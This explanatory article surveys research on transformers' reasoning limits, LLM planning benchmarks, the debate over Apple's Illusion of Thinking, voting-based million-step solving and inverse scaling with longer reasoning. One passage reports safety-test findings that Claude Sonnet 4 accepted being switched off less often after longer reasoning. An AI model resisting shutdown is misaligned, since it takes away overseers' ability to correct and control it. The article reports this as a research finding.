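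Someone who had tested only the version without spaces, at two or three sizes, might have concluded that small transformers cannot multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

### What a transformer can compute before it writes

The central impossibility proofs for transformers concern depth. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, each using only the results of the layer before. Wider layers allow more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence in which each calculation needs the previous result. Adding layers allows a longer sequence, but the number of layers is fixed once the model is built, while problems can keep getting longer.

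Theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier proofs, several by Merrill and Sabharwal, that standard models of a transformer cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ without a chain of thought. Many problems probably lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another, but this depends on a conjecture that most theorists believe and nobody has proved.

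A chain of thought lets a transformer do more steps in sequence than a single pass through its layers allows. The model can store an intermediate result as text and start the next pass from there, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the chain's length can grow polynomially with the input's length (for example, as its square or cube), a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

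This limit does not explain why transformers struggle with multiplication, because multiplication is in TC⁰. A suitable transformer could in principle multiply numbers of any length without writing out intermediate steps, if its internal arithmetic were precise enough. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sensitivity, meaning how often a change to one input digit changes the output. Hahn and Rofin had earlier shown that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs only with very finely tuned weights, which training rarely finds. The middle digits of a product are the most sensitive, and the small models learned them last or not at all.

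### How long the chain has to be

Amiri and colleagues also prove that a transformer multiplying two N-digit binary numbers needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to N. They construct one whose length grows as N log N, which is close to that minimum and much shorter than the school method, whose working grows as N².

The proof depends on a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Each attention head selects exactly one token, whereas in real models it mixes information from many. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing some of the input digits can make the heads select mostly those fixed digits, so that each internal value depends on only a few of the remaining ones. If the chain of thought is short, fixing a few more digits determines every token in it, including the answer, and still leaves most of the input free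 to vary. But the middle digit of the product changes with those free digits, so the model must get some products wrong.

The result also assumes a fixed number of layers and heads as the numbers get longer, and it covers the worst case, not the average one. It describes how the chain must grow, so it does not rule out success without a chain at any particular length. It is therefore consistent with the small models that multiplied four-digit numbers without written steps.

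The bound makes deployed models do more computation but rarely prevents them from answering. They can write thousands of tokens before answering, which is enough for a chain that grows in proportion to the number of digits in most numbers they are likely to be given. They can also use a calculator. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic form of attention would allow shorter chains that a model could still learn. If not, they expect transformers to need tools or a different architecture for problems whose chains become impractically long.

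## What reasoning models and longer thinking changed

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Until then, most models wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt led them to. Planning is a good test of the effect of reasoning models because it takes many steps that depend on one another, and a program can check the result.

### Planning with the names removed

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a list of allowed actions with their conditions and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks stand in stacks, only the top block of a stack can move, and the goal is a particular arrangement.

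Blocksworld appears in many textbooks, so a model might solve it by recalling similar examples. To prevent this, researchers replace the names of the objects and actions with random strings. The logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program does equally well. In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to arithmetic by asking models to add in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10. GPT-4 did much worse than in base 10.

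Early results on planning were poor. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University published papers such as *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022). The Blocksworld problems in the group's benchmark, PlanBench, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 moves. Some early models failed every problem in which the terms had been renamed.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems across eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a program. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

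| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. All three planners had 30 minutes per problem.

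Even after renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the eight domains in its written reasoning from their structure alone. With renaming, it lost a net 7 of the 104 problems it had solved in those four domains, and 7 of 141 in the four it never identified. If the model had depended mainly on recall, it should have lost more in the domains it did not recognise.

The conventional planners keep some advantages. They solve some of these problems in seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips. In Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, LAMA solved 34 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. Conventional planners are also still well ahead at finding the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

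Results also vary from model to model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two models without a planner on PlanBench's renamed Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% and GPT-5.4 only 33%, although the older GPT-5 had solved far larger problems in Corrêa and colleagues' study. Differences in set-up may explain part of this. Corrêa and colleagues included two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes in their prompt, and La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers.

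### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argued that reasoning models still run into a basic limit. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but lacks R1's reasoning training. The models were tested on four puzzles of adjustable size.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

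The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. As the reasoning models neared that point, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

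Shojaee and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit, but the p^n formula produces a similar collapse without any change in ability. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle 0.003% of the time. Its first error would come at around move 100 on average. In the actual ten-disk runs, the first error typically came within about the first 100 moves, but with eight disks it came sooner, at around move 40. The formula also explains why the algorithm didn't help, since a model that knows the right steps can still make errors in carrying them out.

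That explanation can't account for the results on River Crossing, where the models mostly failed at puzzles that need only 11 moves. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

### The replies to Apple

The original River Crossing tests were also flawed because they included impossible puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and marked models down for failing them. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), pointed this out. It also attributed the Hanoi collapse to limits on output length, and reported that models could write a short program that prints the 15-disk solution.

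Lawsen later said the reply was a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. The AI model Claude Opus had written most of it. But its point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper.

The point about output limits is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. The program shows that the models can reproduce the algorithm, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they can carry it out move by move.

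The Decoder also reports a more serious objection from Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Chan asked why the test should cover the model alone, since a model with a tool for running code can solve the puzzle and most people use models with such tools. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, not to get the puzzle solved. Their choice is the right one for the question of scaling alone, which leaves tools out.

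An independent replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of output length. The model's performance still collapsed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

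On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

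Their system calls the model separately for every move. Each call includes a written strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Because no call contains a long history, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the team added disks.

Splitting up the task is not enough, because even one error in 10,000 moves would ruin a solution of this length. The system therefore asks for the same move several times, until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose the model is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

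1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The p^n formula still holds, but p is now the accuracy of the vote rather than of a single answer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per move. GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, and a lead of three was enough. Meyerson and colleagues also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were wrong more often.

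People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so this result shows that a small model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can devise one.

Voting also fails when the model makes the same error every time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places. In the larger puzzles, most moves were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the correct choice less likely on such moves. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces that chance to 23%.

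When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and compared the results. This could reveal that a move would lead to trouble later. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces on each side, while the one-move-at-a-time approach failed beyond 11. The difficult moves were largely different for each model, so they probably reflect quirks of the models rather than the puzzle.

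### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Voting uses extra computation to produce many short answers, but using it on one long answer can make the result worse. Gema and colleagues built tasks to test when this happens and found that different models had different weaknesses.

The simplest tasks are counting questions with irrelevant details. In one example, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all such questions correctly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. It kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers in its answer. With five distracting details, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

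OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distracting details, but it was misled by questions that looked like famous problems. One question describes a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). o3 did better when extra distractions made the birthday problem harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including some students' real grades in the prompt largely corrected this. A third task used logic puzzles, in which the models had to work out who has which job or house from a list of clues. All the model families were less accurate in their longest answers, where they often kept doubting deductions they had already made.

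Longer reasoning also changed some answers about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers after little reasoning and 47% after a lot. The rate for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Gema and colleagues suggested that a confused model may both write more and get the answer wrong. This is a strong objection to one of the study's two methods, which was to collect five answers to each question and sort them by length. That method produced DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% and the clearest results on the logic puzzles. The objection is weaker for the other method, which was to ask the model to reason for longer and compare the average scores. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions appeared with both methods.

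Later work has found the same pattern on other tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted answers by length on four benchmarks. Longer answers scored lower on two and higher on the other two when the prompt contained no distracting material. When it did, they scored lower on all four, although the commenter's objection applies here too. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes find the right answer, keep reasoning, and replace it with a wrong one. Neither study repeated the original tasks, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 would still fail them.

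More computation usually helps on difficult work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 5 million to 30 million tokens per problem on five benchmarks, at least ten times the usual budget. Scores rose substantially in mathematics, expert knowledge and computer tasks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A model that fails with a small budget may therefore have just run out of tokens. In one version of the test, however, the models learned whether each attempt was correct and could try again. A larger budget can't lower the score under that rule, so that version could not have detected the harm that Gema and colleagues found.

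### Size, training or computation

The gains since 2023 could come from larger models, better training or more computation per answer. Computation per answer is the easiest to isolate, because the same model can run with different amounts of reasoning. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, measured the effect of raising the reasoning setting from low to high. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gained about as much as the difference between two frontier models. A gain of this size raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to roughly 65–70%.

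Extra tokens help a model more when it has learned how to use them. Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of models that share an underlying network, one with long reasoning and one without. They gave both the same token budget, so the model without long reasoning could make more attempts. Both kinds solved about the same share of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least once, but the reasoning models solved more puzzles of medium difficulty. Size can't explain that difference, and the other models' extra attempts did not make up for it.

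Anthropic's models show the same pattern as GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, as the Japanese news site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress includes more efficient pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the statement is evidence against scale as the main cause but doesn't show which improvement mattered most. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so scale may also have contributed indirectly by letting researchers test more ideas.

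The timing of progress is weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, five months before o1 came out, although such dates are approximate. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models for the speedup.

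Model size may still have contributed to the planning results. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

### Capabilities in late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One error can spoil a long proof like this, so the p^n formula predicts failure if nothing corrects the errors.

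The best models still fail to solve some shorter problems. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on 255 puzzles written by people, at 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1%.

Open-ended work is harder still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index.
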